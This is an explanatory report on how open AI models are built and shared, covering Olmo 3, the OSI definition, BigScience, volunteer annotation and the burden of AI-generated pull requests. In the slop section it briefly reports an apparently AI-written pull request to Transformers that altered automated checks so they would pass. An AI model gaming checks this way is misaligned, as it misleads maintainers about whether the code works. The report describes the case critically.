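# Open-source AI development as distributed collaboration

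## What is an open AI model, and how is one made?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program continues text well. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own or their partners' machines and sell access to the models. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware, train it further and share the result, and the original developer may never know. Open-source AI development has grown up around this practice. Companies, public institutes, academics and volunteers publish models, datasets and tools, and far more people adapt them.

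### From raw text to a released model

Few developers show every step in making a model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, does, so its Olmo 3 models, released in late 2025, are a convenient example. The larger of the two sizes has 32 billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards, but bigger models go through much the same stages.

Making a model starts with collecting text. Ai2's release announcement, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a pool of about 9.3 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from web pages, scientific PDFs, code, mathematics problems and encyclopedias. The team removed duplicates and poor pages, raised the share of code and mathematics, and ended with a training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens. It had to write much of the software itself, including a tool that removes test questions from the training data, since a model's test score is meaningless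 if it has already seen the answers.

In pre-training, the model works through this text, learning to predict each next token, and each error shifts its weights a little. The technical report *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a main run of 5.5 trillion tokens, which took about nine and a half days on 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips and then 35 days on 1,024. Two short stages followed. In "mid-training", the team trained two copies of the model in parallel, each on 100 billion tokens of harder material such as code and mathematics, and merged them. The team then trained the merged model on long documents for about a day so that it could take in up to 65,000 tokens at once. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant.

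Post-training teaches the base model to answer requests, in three steps. First, the model learns to imitate worked examples. Next, in direct preference optimisation, it trains on pairs of answers, and its weights are adjusted to favour the better answer in each pair. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, many of them in mathematics and code where a program can check the answer, and training reinforces whatever led to success. The three steps took about nine days, partly because Ai2 repeated each one at several settings to see which worked. From the same base model, Ai2 made a "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and later an "Instruct" version, which answers directly. Ai2 then ran the reinforcement learning for 21 more days on 224 chips, and the Think model gained over 20 points on one test of instruction-following.

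The developers evaluate their models throughout, because nearly every choice above depends on the results. To pick a data mix, they train small models on the candidate mixes and compare how the models perform. Small models often do no better than chance on hard tests, so Ettinger and colleagues built a test suite that pools related tasks and adds substitute measures on which small models' scores differ.

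Olmo 3 took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, counting from the start of training to the evaluation of the first Think model. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. This covers one run of a recipe the team already had, but not salaries or the research that produced the recipe. The often-quoted $5.576 million for DeepSeek V3, a much larger Chinese model, was also calculated from chip-hours. The Olmo 3 report lists 67 authors from nine institutions, which gives some idea of the expertise involved.

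Releasing a model takes few resources compared with making it. The developer uploads files, usually to the Hub, a website run by the company Hugging Face that hosts most open models and datasets. Ai2 uploaded the weights from each stage, the data, the code for training and evaluation, and the training logs. Most developers upload the final weights and the code to run them, often with a report on how they trained the model.

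### Why weights are not source code

The term "open source" comes from software. A programmer who finds a fault in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, can open the right file, correct the line and rebuild the program. Nobody can do that with 32 billion weights, because there is no single line to correct when a model gets a date wrong or fails to refuse a request. The European Open Source AI Index, which ranks models by openness, calls weights "the most inscrutable component". To change a model's behaviour, people usually train it further, then test whether the change worked and whether it made anything else worse. To change what went into pre-training, they have to run pre-training again. For Olmo 3, that would cost millions of dollars even with every file available, and the new model would probably not match the old one exactly.

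Weights are still far easier to alter than a compiled program whose source is secret. Further training on a modest dataset can teach a model a new language or specialty without the original developer's help. But the user cannot see or revisit the developer's earlier decisions. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) points out that if the developer shares neither data nor code, its choices become everyone else's defaults.

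### The Open Source AI Definition and the quarrel over data

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence and whatever else the developer holds back. Open-source AI is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the body that maintains the definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under the Open Source Initiative's text, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, changed or unchanged. Those freedoms are empty without the right materials, so the developer must also supply:

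- data information, meaning a description of all the training data that would let a skilled person build "a substantially equivalent system", along with lists of the data that is public or obtainable from third parties and where to get it;
- the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the system;
- the parameters, that is, the weights and other settings.

Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. Ai2's earlier OLMo and Google's T5 passed, as did Pythia, from the research collective EleutherAI. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed.

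The definition does not require developers to publish all of the training data, which was the most disputed point in its drafting. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to critics, gives two main reasons for the omission. The first is that laws that let developers train on a text often forbid them from sharing it, and nobody can post patients' records on the web. Requiring full publication would limit open-source AI to models whose training data could all be freely shared, which the OSI calls a tiny niche. If a hospital described its data well, another hospital could assemble records of the same structure from its own patients and train its own model. The second reason is practical. The volunteers who worked on the definition judged that the code for training and data processing mattered more than the data to someone modifying a model.

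Critics reply that nobody can independently rebuild the model without the data. A contributor to *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a thread on the OSI's forum, complained that Mistral could release its weights under a standard open-source licence and take credit for openness while keeping all the data and code secret. That is a good objection to judging by the licence alone, but the final definition also rules out such a release.

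Research on reinforcement learning gives the critics a better case. Ettinger and colleagues point to findings that, on some open-weight models, meaningless rewards raised test scores as much as correct ones did. The test questions may already have been in the training data, in which case the apparent learning was partly recall. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the data, and a description would help only if it were detailed enough to show whether particular questions were included.

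So the OSI seems right about modification, which people mostly do by training the weights further, but less convincing about study. In its own answers, it concedes that training data is important for studying a model. It also says there that developers must share openly licensed data, although the definition itself requires only a list of public data and where to get it. In a non-binding document from May 2026, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), the group of large advanced economies, said that a developer may withhold training data from an open-source release only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped to draft that document, acknowledges that this exception is narrower than its own. Practical obstacles remain. RedMonk's *What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026* (2026), a report by a software analyst firm, found no consensus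 on data licences, or even on who should decide about them.

The dispute currently makes little practical difference for the strongest models. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the OSI asks for. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026) looked at 40 models and found that half had an open-source licence, half had a more restrictive one, and none came with the full training code. Fully open models do exist, including Olmo, Pythia and Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre built and published with its data. RedMonk left Olmo and Pythia out of its sample because they do not compete with the leading models.

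### Openness as a matter of degree

If nearly every model of commercial interest fails a yes-or-no test, the test sorts them poorly. The rival approach is older than the definition. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system, as with DeepMind's Gopher at its announcement.
2. Staged: the developer releases it in steps. OpenAI put out GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied the risks in between.
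3. Hosted: people use the model through the developer's own interface, as with ChatGPT.
4. Cloud or API access: other people's software can send the model requests, and sometimes customers can fine-tune it there.
5. Downloadable: the weights are out, but other parts, such as the training data, are not.
6. Fully open: everything is available, as with EleutherAI's GPT-J.

The more open a model is, the more outsiders can audit and study it, and the less its developer can do about misuse. The step from the fourth level to the fifth matters most for safety, because a developer that runs the model can watch for abuse and cut a user off. Once people have the weights, they can strip out the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Releasing a model in stages does not always prevent the weights from leaking. In 2022 the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its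 developer began offering hosted access.

The G7 ministers also treat openness as a spectrum, but they grade only models that people can download:

| G7 tier | Weights and code to run them | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | yes | yes | all of it | open source |
| Open Source AI | yes | yes | all that can be shared, a description of the rest | open source |
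| Open Weights AI | yes | not required | not required | open source |
| Weights Available AI | yes | not required | not required | restricts use |

In ordinary usage, "open-weight" covers the bottom two rows together. Some releases don't fit neatly into any of the four tiers. For example, Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). A gradient describes such a release better than a definition can, but treating openness as a gradient also makes it easier for a company to call itself open without saying how open it is. Loose labelling is already common. Toscano (2025), in *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, collected about 20,000 models from the Hub by searching for "open" and "open source", and found that nearly 60% of those labelled "open" had no licence.

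### What counts as collaboration

Many open-weight models come from a single company that works in private until release. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 17 developers from 14 projects, uses a definition of open collaboration that can include such work. Under this definition, people build on something publicly shared and publicly release what they make from it. Collaboration can be direct, when two or more parties work together towards a common goal, or indirect, when one party reuses what another has published, in which case the two may never communicate.

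Collaboration in this sense requires sharing the result. A student who uploads a compressed copy of a model for others to use is collaborating, but a firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model and keeps its version to itself is not, although it benefits from the commons. Linåker and colleagues report that most projects develop first and release afterwards, so most of the collaboration on open models happens after the weights are published.

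### From GPT-NeoX to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In February 2022 EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion weights, and in July the BigScience workshop, a project of more than a thousand researchers, released BLOOM. Companies soon took the lead. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. That August OpenAI, which had long kept its leading models closed, released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. Chinese developers led for most of 2026, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in August. In October Meta released Muse Spark Open, which Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged the strongest American open model by a wide margin. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reported that by 3 December the leading American open-weight model was Amazon's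 Ergo, released two days earlier, and the overall open-weight leader was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November and about three months behind the best closed models.

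## Who does the work behind open models?

Most open models are released under one organisation's name, but people outside it usually did part of the work. Some wrote the text the model learned from, others wrote or rated sample answers, and others maintain the software used to train and run it. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 people from 14 projects and describe in detail how developers share out this work.

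### Fourteen projects and six kinds of work

The researchers first searched the Hub for text-generating models whose base models people had adapted more than 100 times. They kept the 250 with the most downloads in the previous month and favoured those that also drew a lot of discussion. This search found no community-run projects, so they added projects they already knew about, which supplied 11 of the 17 interviewees. The final list includes Meta's Llama, a team at the Chinese company Ant Group, AI Singapore, whose SEA-LION models cover Southeast Asian languages, and Masakhane, a grassroots network that works on African languages.

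Across these projects, people collaborated on models, data, software, evaluation, compute, and community work such as writing documentation and answering newcomers' questions. Some of these are much easier to contribute to than others. Training a large model takes rare skills and expensive hardware, and each part has to fit with the rest. Someone can write a guide or add a test in their own language without changing anything else.

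Most of the collaboration comes after a model's release, partly because pre-training is hard to share. Many companies treat their pre-training methods as trade secrets. Copyright makes datasets risky to share, and teams that have paid to clean one are reluctant to give it away. Much training code works only on its owner's internal systems. Partners also have to sign up early because a collaboration changes which experiments the team runs, an interviewee from Ai2 explained. Even projects with a large following involve few people at this stage. SpeakLeash, the Polish foundation behind the Bielik models, has more than 3,500 people in its online chat group, about 100 of them active, but a small internal team does most of the training. Its interviewee thought involving 300 people would only make the work less efficient.

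Post-training is even more closed, because developers guard their methods and change them too quickly for outsiders to keep up. But Hugging Face gave startups unfinished versions of its small SmolLM model to test, and BAAI, a research institute in Beijing, published a post-training dataset called Infinity Instruct. Within three months, outside developers had used the dataset on more than 130 models.

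After release, outsiders adapt the model, test it and report faults. Hugging Face (2026) puts independent developers' share of downloads at 39% in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. This stage has obstacles too. Research teams often lack the time or money to make the code they publish usable elsewhere. The Ant Group interviewee said that his team works behind China's firewall and copies its updates to public sites about once a week, and that he could not apply for a Llama licence because he was in mainland China.

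Linåker and colleagues sort the projects into five types: projects run by one company, by one research institute, or by several institutes together, and volunteer projects sponsored by a nonprofit or by a company. Volunteers have real freedom in some of these projects, but a core team or contracted partners nearly always decide how to train the main model. Hugging Face's chief scientist had the final say even in BigScience.

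The interviewees' motives varied. Many wanted their own languages to work well in AI systems. Masakhane's interviewee said African researchers often had to pay for datasets collected in Africa, so the group made its own. The German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS's reason was that taxpayers had funded 800,000 hours of chip time for its model, Teuken. Others wanted to learn, to reproduce closed models in the open, or to make a name that would help them find a job. Several had found that adapting an existing model was cheaper than building a new one. Companies also had commercial reasons.

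People gave these motives to researchers who had asked about their projects, and they may have presented them favourably. The sample also has limits, most of which the authors acknowledge. It leans towards successful, well-known projects on one website, and includes no one interviewed as an ordinary user or annotator. One of the four authors works at Hugging Face, which ran one of the projects and coordinated another. The study is good evidence that these forms of collaboration exist, but it can't show how common they are. The authors were also struck by how little interviewees talked about safety, though this may partly reflect the interview guide, which covered collaboration, motives and governance.

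### Writers who never signed up

The largest group of contributors is the people who wrote the training text, most of whom don't know they contributed. Those who wrote the text used to train Olmo 3, for example, were mostly writing for human readers. Developers often get such text from collections compiled by others. BAAI's interviewee named two main sources: Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages, and the Pile, a cleaned-up collection published by EleutherAI.

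Nobody pays Wikipedia's editors when their writing is used to train a model, and the model's documentation may mention Wikipedia without mentioning any of them. Like open-source programmers, these editors agreed to let others reuse their work, usually on condition of credit. But many of them agreed before chatbots existed, and a chatbot's answer seldom shows whose writing shaped it.

People whose work is used as training data have little say in what happens to it. A website's owner can ask Common Crawl not to collect the site's pages, and Linåker and colleagues report that complaints from rights holders have led some developers to filter their data more carefully. Otherwise, the model's developer decides what to keep and how heavily to weight it.

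### Volunteer annotators

To turn a base model into an assistant, developers need examples of good answers. In early 2023, few large public collections of handwritten examples existed. OpenAssistant, a project hosted by the nonprofit LAION, asked the public to make one. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a website that split each conversation into small tasks. One volunteer wrote a question, another replied as if they were the assistant, and others rated and ranked the replies. Because each task stood alone, volunteers could leave at any time without spoiling a conversation.

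More than 13,500 volunteers helped build a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, about 5% of them machine-written, and 461,292 ratings. Volunteers completed only 10,968 of the 66,497 conversations. Most of the others contain only an opening question, which was a popular part to write. Models trained on the data generally did better on standard tests than their base models, but were still far behind closed models in some areas. On a coding test, the best of them scored 20% and ChatGPT scored 72%.

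Aya, run by the nonprofit arm of the Canadian company Cohere, focused on languages that other datasets neglected. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered and produced 204,114 pairs of requests and answers in 65 languages. Volunteers wrote new pairs, edited existing ones and rated each other's work.

A small number of people did much of the work behind these totals. Aya's annotators were active for five days on average. In 12 languages, five people or fewer wrote all the data, and the Zulu and Sindhi data each came from one person. One prolific volunteer made 3,684 contributions in the wrong format, giving the start of a passage as the request without any instruction to continue it. The project also lost a group of 35 Burmese volunteers, who withdrew as fighting spread in Myanmar. OpenAssistant also relied heavily on a few enthusiasts.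 Of the 270 people who answered its survey, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26. The survey went out on the project's chat server, so it probably over-represents the keenest volunteers, but they also wrote a large share of the data.

Neither OpenAssistant nor Aya paid its volunteers. Both awarded points and ranked people on leaderboards, and OpenAssistant published the names of volunteers who wanted to be listed. Aya mailed gifts to committed volunteers, though not to Palestine, where sending one T-shirt would have cost $294. It also gave some volunteers academic credit. Of the 33 authors on the dataset paper, 14 are listed as members of Cohere's research community instead of under an employer or university.

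The volunteers had less influence over the resulting models. Aya's organisers had planned around the 101 languages covered by mT5, an existing Google model. Wolof, a West African language, was not one of them, but volunteers contributed so much of it that the organisers added it to the dataset. *Aya Model* (2024), the companion paper on the model, reports that the team had to leave the Wolof data out of training.

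### Paid data workers

Some open projects also pay for data. SCB 10X, the Thai group behind the Typhoon models, told Linåker and colleagues that it hired outside help to collect and label data. Aya used professionals to correct machine-translated test questions in six languages. One question asked whether "bleak" or "weary" was a species of fish, but the translation software had turned it into a choice between the Spanish words for "discouraged" and "tired".

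Much less is known about these paid workers than about the volunteers. Whoever commissions their work sets the task and normally owns the result, and the workers' names need not appear anywhere. Masakhane's interviewee warned against "extractive relationships" and recommended asking contributors whether they would prefer money, authorship or some other recognition. Asking seems sensible for volunteers too, since a student may prefer authorship to a small fee, while someone who gives up paid work to translate may need the money.

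### Synthetic data and shared environments

By 2026 developers had replaced much of this volunteer annotation with two other methods. One is synthetic data, meaning examples that a model writes. A developer gives a capable model a set of topics or sample questions, has it write many more questions with answers, and uses software or a second model to discard the bad ones. Stanford's Alpaca dataset already had 52,000 synthetic examples in 2023. Kilcher and colleagues thought such datasets too limited in complexity, creativity and quality, which was a large part of their case for recruiting volunteers. Their objection has become weaker as the models that write the examples have improved.

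Lower cost is another reason to produce training data automatically. The Aya project released 513 million examples alongside its 204,114 human-written or human-edited pairs, and it made nearly all of those examples by putting existing datasets into templates or translating them by machine. Volunteers approved about 81% of the original human-written examples they rated, but only about half of those from an older collection made with templates.

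The second replacement is the reinforcement-learning environment, a package containing tasks, whatever a model needs to attempt them, and a program that scores the attempts. For a coding task, it might hold a faulty program, a way to run commands, and tests that pass only once the fault is fixed. Nobody has to write an example answer. Other developers can train their own models in a published environment, including models much better than any that existed when it was written.

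Anyone fluent in Telugu could contribute to Aya, but building an environment usually requires a programmer. Answers in mathematics and code are also much easier to score than most of what Aya's volunteers cared about. They made a point of including Sathakams, a traditional form of Telugu poetry whose quality no test program can reliably judge. Fluent speakers remain hard to replace for languages in which models still write poorly.

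People still collect data in areas where there is little text to imitate. Hugging Face counted 26,991 robotics datasets on the Hub in 2025, up from 1,145 a year earlier, and robotics is now the Hub's largest dataset category. Community members contributed many of these datasets, including recordings of robots doing household tasks.

### Maintainers of shared tools

Nearly all these projects depend on a few pieces of free software. PyTorch supplies the basic operations for training. vLLM serves a model to many users at once, and llama.cpp runs compressed models on ordinary computers. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness runs the same tests in the same way on different models, so people can compare the scores. Meta's engineers started PyTorch, researchers at Berkeley started vLLM, and llama.cpp began as one programmer's side project.

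Employers pay many core maintainers of such tools for at least some of their time. Outside contributors usually get no pay from the project, although some need the change for their own jobs. EleutherAI's interviewee said that the few outsiders who contribute to its training library mostly use it at work, in universities or companies. Maintainers and contributors get better credit than annotators, because a project's public code history shows who made each change.

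A contributor proposes a change by opening a "pull request", and a maintainer reviews it and decides whether to merge it. EleutherAI invites suggestions but makes the final decision, since thousands of people run its evaluation software in production and a careless change could break their work. Small contributions can still help many people. Ai2's team found and reported a fault in how PyTorch shuffled numbers, which potentially helped everyone who trains models with PyTorch.

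This arrangement relies on maintainers having time to read what strangers send them. AI coding agents have made it very easy to produce a plausible pull request, but checking one still takes a person's attention.

### What coding agents do to maintainers

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, tried to measure the effect of AI slop on 294 widely used projects. "Slop" is low-quality AI output, and a DDoS attack floods a server with more requests than it can handle. They used activity from 2023 and 2024 to forecast 2025. Pull requests in 2025 were 6.8% above the forecast, or about 520 extra a week. People who contributed to a project only once had their work merged 18% less often than forecast.

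The title overstates these numbers. About 497 of the 520 extra pull requests came from people who contributed more than once, so the data do not show a flood of one-time contributors. The researchers expected more issues (reports of faults and requests for features) but found 8% fewer. They had no comparison group, so their estimate of AI's effect includes the effects of anything else that changed in 2025. The fall in one-time contributors' success is large enough to take seriously, but the data end in December 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since then.

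*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as slop, and found 1,786 up to the end of July 2026. The monthly count rose from 62 in January to a peak of 342 in May. Projects merged 0.6% of these pull requests, and only 13.9% of their authors had said at the outset that they used AI.

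Open AI development was especially affected. A quarter of the flagged pull requests, 454 from 298 people, went to Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models. Its maintainers merged none of them. One of them changed the automated checks so that they would pass. vLLM's maintainers rejected one pull request that lacked evidence of testing and another that nobody had discussed beforehand, and in a third case they banned the author.

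Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any flagged pull requests. That is probably a large undercount, since most maintainers who receive slop have no reason to call it that. But some labels may be unfair. In 117 cases the maintainer's stated reason was essentially that the work looked AI-generated, and in 439 the maintainer gave no reason.

Having AI review contributions doesn't necessarily reduce maintainers' workload. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied projects that adopted GitHub's AI code reviewer in 2025. Review of human contributions became faster, but the tool attracted more contributions, and maintainers' total workload rose. Over time, people contributed less while bots kept up their higher rate, and the bots' pull requests took longer to review.

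Many projects have adopted rules for AI-written contributions. Some reject them altogether, while others accept them as long as a person understands and takes responsibility for the code, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a review of research on the subject. Afroz and colleagues surveyed 229 people who work on open-source software and found the most support for defences that take little effort. For example, 71% said they would be likely to close suspicious submissions without reviewing them, but only 34% would bring in more people to help sort submissions.

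These defences save time now, but they may deprive projects of future maintainers, who often start by sending small, flawed fixes. Reviewers used to be able to tell from a newcomer's mistakes what they had misunderstood, and could teach them. One mentor told a mailing list that reviewing now felt like "free work for robots". Afroz and colleagues expect projects that shut out newcomers to decline slowly, though it is too early for their data to show this.

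### The closing of decomp.dev

Agents can also disrupt a volunteer community when their work is good. The website decomp.dev tracked hobbyists' efforts to decompile video games, or reconstruct their source code from the finished programs. In the strictest form of the hobby, the new code must compile to exactly the same machine instructions as the original. Decompiling a game this way used to take groups of volunteers years.

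The programmer Simon Willison wrote about a hobbyist whose work on the game *Snowboard Kids 2* sped up enormously after he switched to Claude Opus 4.5 and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The chart of his progress came from decomp.dev. Koebler (2026) reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that AI was doing such work "trivially" by October 2026.

That month the site's operator, Luke Street, announced that he was closing it. He blamed low-effort AI contributions and people who copied existing projects to continue them separately (Adam, 2026, *KI-Müll zwingt decomp.dev zum Herunterfahren*). Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* reported that the site took down its public index but will keep its records of existing projects.

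This was one person's decision about one site, and decompilation has become easier than ever. But the hobbyists had needed each other partly because the work was hard. Someone with a coding agent can now take a group's published work and finish decompiling the game alone.

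## How do volunteers and public institutions build a whole model together?

Volunteers can write training examples one at a time, in their own languages and in their spare time. Pre-training is much harder to split up. Hundreds of chips have to run together for weeks or months. Before they start, someone has to decide what text the model will learn from, how large it will be and how its parts fit together. Some groups try to train over the internet on scattered machines, but most projects still need a data centre and someone to pay for it.

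BigScience, which ran from January 2021 to May 2022 and produced the model BLOOM, is a good case to study because its participants described their work in unusual detail.

### The supercomputer came first

In late 2020 Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face began talking with Stéphane Requena of GENCI, which owns the French public supercomputer Jean Zay, and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, which operates it. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, recount that the three discussed what a machine with nearly 2,700 GPUs could offer AI research. They soon settled on the project's main goal, training a language model with around 100 billion weights, before the other participants joined. The project then applied for a large grant of computing time, stressing openness, inclusion and responsibility.

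More than 1,200 people eventually registered. The organisers started with 10 working groups, and participants added others until there were 30, covering topics such as data, model design, engineering, evaluation and law. People could join as many groups as they liked. Each group had chairs, and the chairs of all the groups held a joint call every two weeks. The project tried to decide by consensus, which meant addressing the concerns of anyone affected by a decision, or expert in its subject, before going ahead. Most discussion took place in writing because participants lived on several continents.

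BigScience never became a legal organisation. This made it easy for people working in industry to take part without formal approval from their managers, although some companies' lawyers were warier of joining a project with no legal status. It also meant the project could not pay contributors or buy data licences. Akiki and colleagues could identify 365 people who had contributed directly to the released work, about 30% of those who had registered.

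### How volunteers chose the training text

Volunteers had the most influence over the training data. The dataset, ROOTS, contains 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues explain in *BLOOM* (2022) that the organisers began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. On the advice of language communities, they then added languages related to Swahili, Hindi and Urdu. After that, any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose its sources and guide its processing.

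Participants held hackathons, some with groups such as Masakhane, to find sources. These and related efforts produced a list of 252 sources. Fluent speakers also set each language's filters, which removed spam and garbled text. The filters were meant to keep anything "written by humans for humans", whatever its grammar or subject.

The listed sources did not contain enough text for a model that large, so the team took 38% of ROOTS from OSCAR, a dataset made from Common Crawl's web pages. Some of the languages they included have very little text. English makes up 30% of ROOTS, while more than 20 languages of sub-Saharan Africa together make up about 0.025%. Chitumbuka, spoken in Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes, roughly the length of a novella. Wolof, which Aya's organisers later had to leave out of their model, has 3.6 megabytes.

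Another group worked on who should control the data. It designed an international network of organisations that would host text under agreements with the rights holders, which would set out what others could do with it. The group could not set up the network before training began, so in the meantime BigScience asked some owners for permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde*. It also kept the sources separate until late in the processing so that it could handle each one individually. BigScience published 223 of the 498 datasets that make up ROOTS and invited researchers to apply for access to the rest.

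Ideally, the project would have agreed on rules for the data before looking for sources, and found the sources before cleaning them. But the supercomputer would be available only at certain times, so the groups had to do much of this work in parallel.

### Who designed and trained BLOOM?

A much smaller group designed the model. The BLOOM paper credits 22 people with work on the architecture, the arrangement of the model's parts. They trained small models, with up to 6.7 billion weights, using different designs and compared them on tasks the models had not been trained to do. This gave people without a common boss a way to settle disagreements. For example, BLOOM uses ALiBi, a method that helps a model take account of the distance between words, because it did better than two common alternatives.

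The team went against its own test results at least once. An extra processing step near the start of the model made it worse at unfamiliar tasks, but the step had helped stabilise an earlier trial with 104 billion weights. The team kept it so that the main run would not fail. Le Scao and colleagues later thought the step might have been unnecessary, because the instability may have come from a number format that the final run did not use.

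Training the full 176-billion-weight model took about three and a half months on 384 GPUs. One or two GPUs failed each week, but spare machines took over automatically, and the cluster saved the model every three hours. A software fault and a shortage of disk space each stopped training for several hours. The paper credits 28 people with engineering, including Requena and Lavallée.

The paper names the BigScience Workshop as its author, followed by 35 "major contributors" and then longer lists arranged by type of work. The dataset list alone names more than 100 people. Credit mattered more than usual because most participants were unpaid, and some hoped the visibility would help their careers.

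Many BigScience participants shared decisions about languages, sources and filters, but the model's size and timetable depended on the grant. Hugging Face's chief scientist had the final say. The company also supplied two programme managers, one full-time, and added staff when consensus was too slow for a deadline. Akiki and colleagues doubt the project would have accomplished as much without that help. Three of the paper's seven authors worked at Hugging Face, so they had reason to think well of its role, but they are also frank about how much the volunteers depended on it.

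They also concede that far fewer people could have trained a multilingual model. Training one would have taken only the engineers, some of the model designers, and enough people to filter an existing web dataset. The others mainly made the project more careful and more inclusive, and helped produce at least 16 papers besides ROOTS and BLOOM. In a survey at the end, participants rated communication highly within their groups but much lower between groups. Most suggestions for next time included more steering. Only 24 people answered, and they were probably among the more committed. BigScience released BLOOM under a licence that forbids certain uses.

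### Four other ways to run a project

Several groups have since built models with fewer people and a more permanent organisation.

| Group | Who decides | Who pays | Main language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | a small core, at first all volunteers | donors of chips and money | GPT-NeoX-20B (2022), Pythia (2023) |
| Marin | a small core, after public discussion of each experiment | Google (chips), Stanford, the nonprofit Open Athena | Marin 8B and 32B (2025), a model with 129 billion weights (2026) |
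| Ai2 | salaried researchers and managers, under a board | a foundation set up on Paul Allen's instructions, the US government, Nvidia | Olmo 3 (2025), Olmo Hybrid and Olmicro (2026) |
| Swiss AI Initiative | academic leads at two universities | Swiss public institutions | Apertus 8B and 70B (2025) |

EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online chat group for people who wanted an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. The people who did the work largely decided how to do it. The cloud company CoreWeave provided the chips for GPT-NeoX-20B. In 2023 the group became a nonprofit with paid staff. Le Scao and colleagues describe it as the only non-corporate group outside China that was developing large language models before BigScience. Several of its members also worked on BLOOM, and BigScience used EleutherAI's test suite to compare designs. EleutherAI had no working groups for ethics or data law on BigScience's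 scale, and it needed far less coordination.

Marin, which started at Stanford, tries to make the research process public. A contributor proposes an experiment on the code-sharing site GitHub, others can criticise the plan and code before the experiment runs, and anyone can follow the results, including failures. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, call this an "open lab". Marin also invites outsiders to upload datasets and compete to find the fastest way to train a model to a given standard.

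But a project that anyone can join may still have very few people doing the work. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the team was down to one full-time engineer when it began its largest run of the year in June. A few doctoral students gave advice when they weren't busy with their dissertations. The team started with a method it trusted and changed it during the run as problems came up. Google, which supplied the chips and had an interest in promoting them, called Marin 32B the best open-source base model at the time of its release. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) notes that Open Athena now does most of the development.

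Ai2 is run much more like a company. It employed about 200 people in early 2026, not all of whom worked on language models, and its managers can assign staff to a project for months. Outsiders can suggest changes to its code or build on a release, but they do not vote on what goes into the next Olmo.

The Swiss project, Apertus, relies on existing institutions. Its three leads work at the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, provided the machine. The Swiss AI Initiative also lists two advisers from the law firm Vischer, which fits the project's aim of respecting data owners' wishes. If a website's owner had asked AI crawlers to stay away, the team removed the site's pages, even from collections made before the request. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages.

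All four groups publish more than the weights. They generally release the code, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and either the training data or instructions for rebuilding it from public sources. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of a series of small models, links to the numbers behind every chart in the team's article about the series.

### Why these models are behind the frontier

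None of these groups has a model that competes with Kimi K3.1 Pro or the other leading open-weight models of late 2026. Their own claims are mostly limited to fully open models. Ettinger and colleagues call Olmo 3.1 Think 32B the strongest *fully open* reasoning model released up to that point, and the Apertus team also compares its work mainly with fully open models. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training, writes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that Olmo is "obviously far from the frontier in performance", even compared with models of a similar size.

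Compute is an obvious explanation. A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six operations per weight per token. By that rule, BLOOM took about 4 × 10²³ operations, Olmo 3's main run about 1.1 × 10²⁴, and the larger Apertus about 6 × 10²⁴. Marin's 129-billion-weight model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token. It came four years after BLOOM and took about 10²³ operations, a quarter of BLOOM's total.

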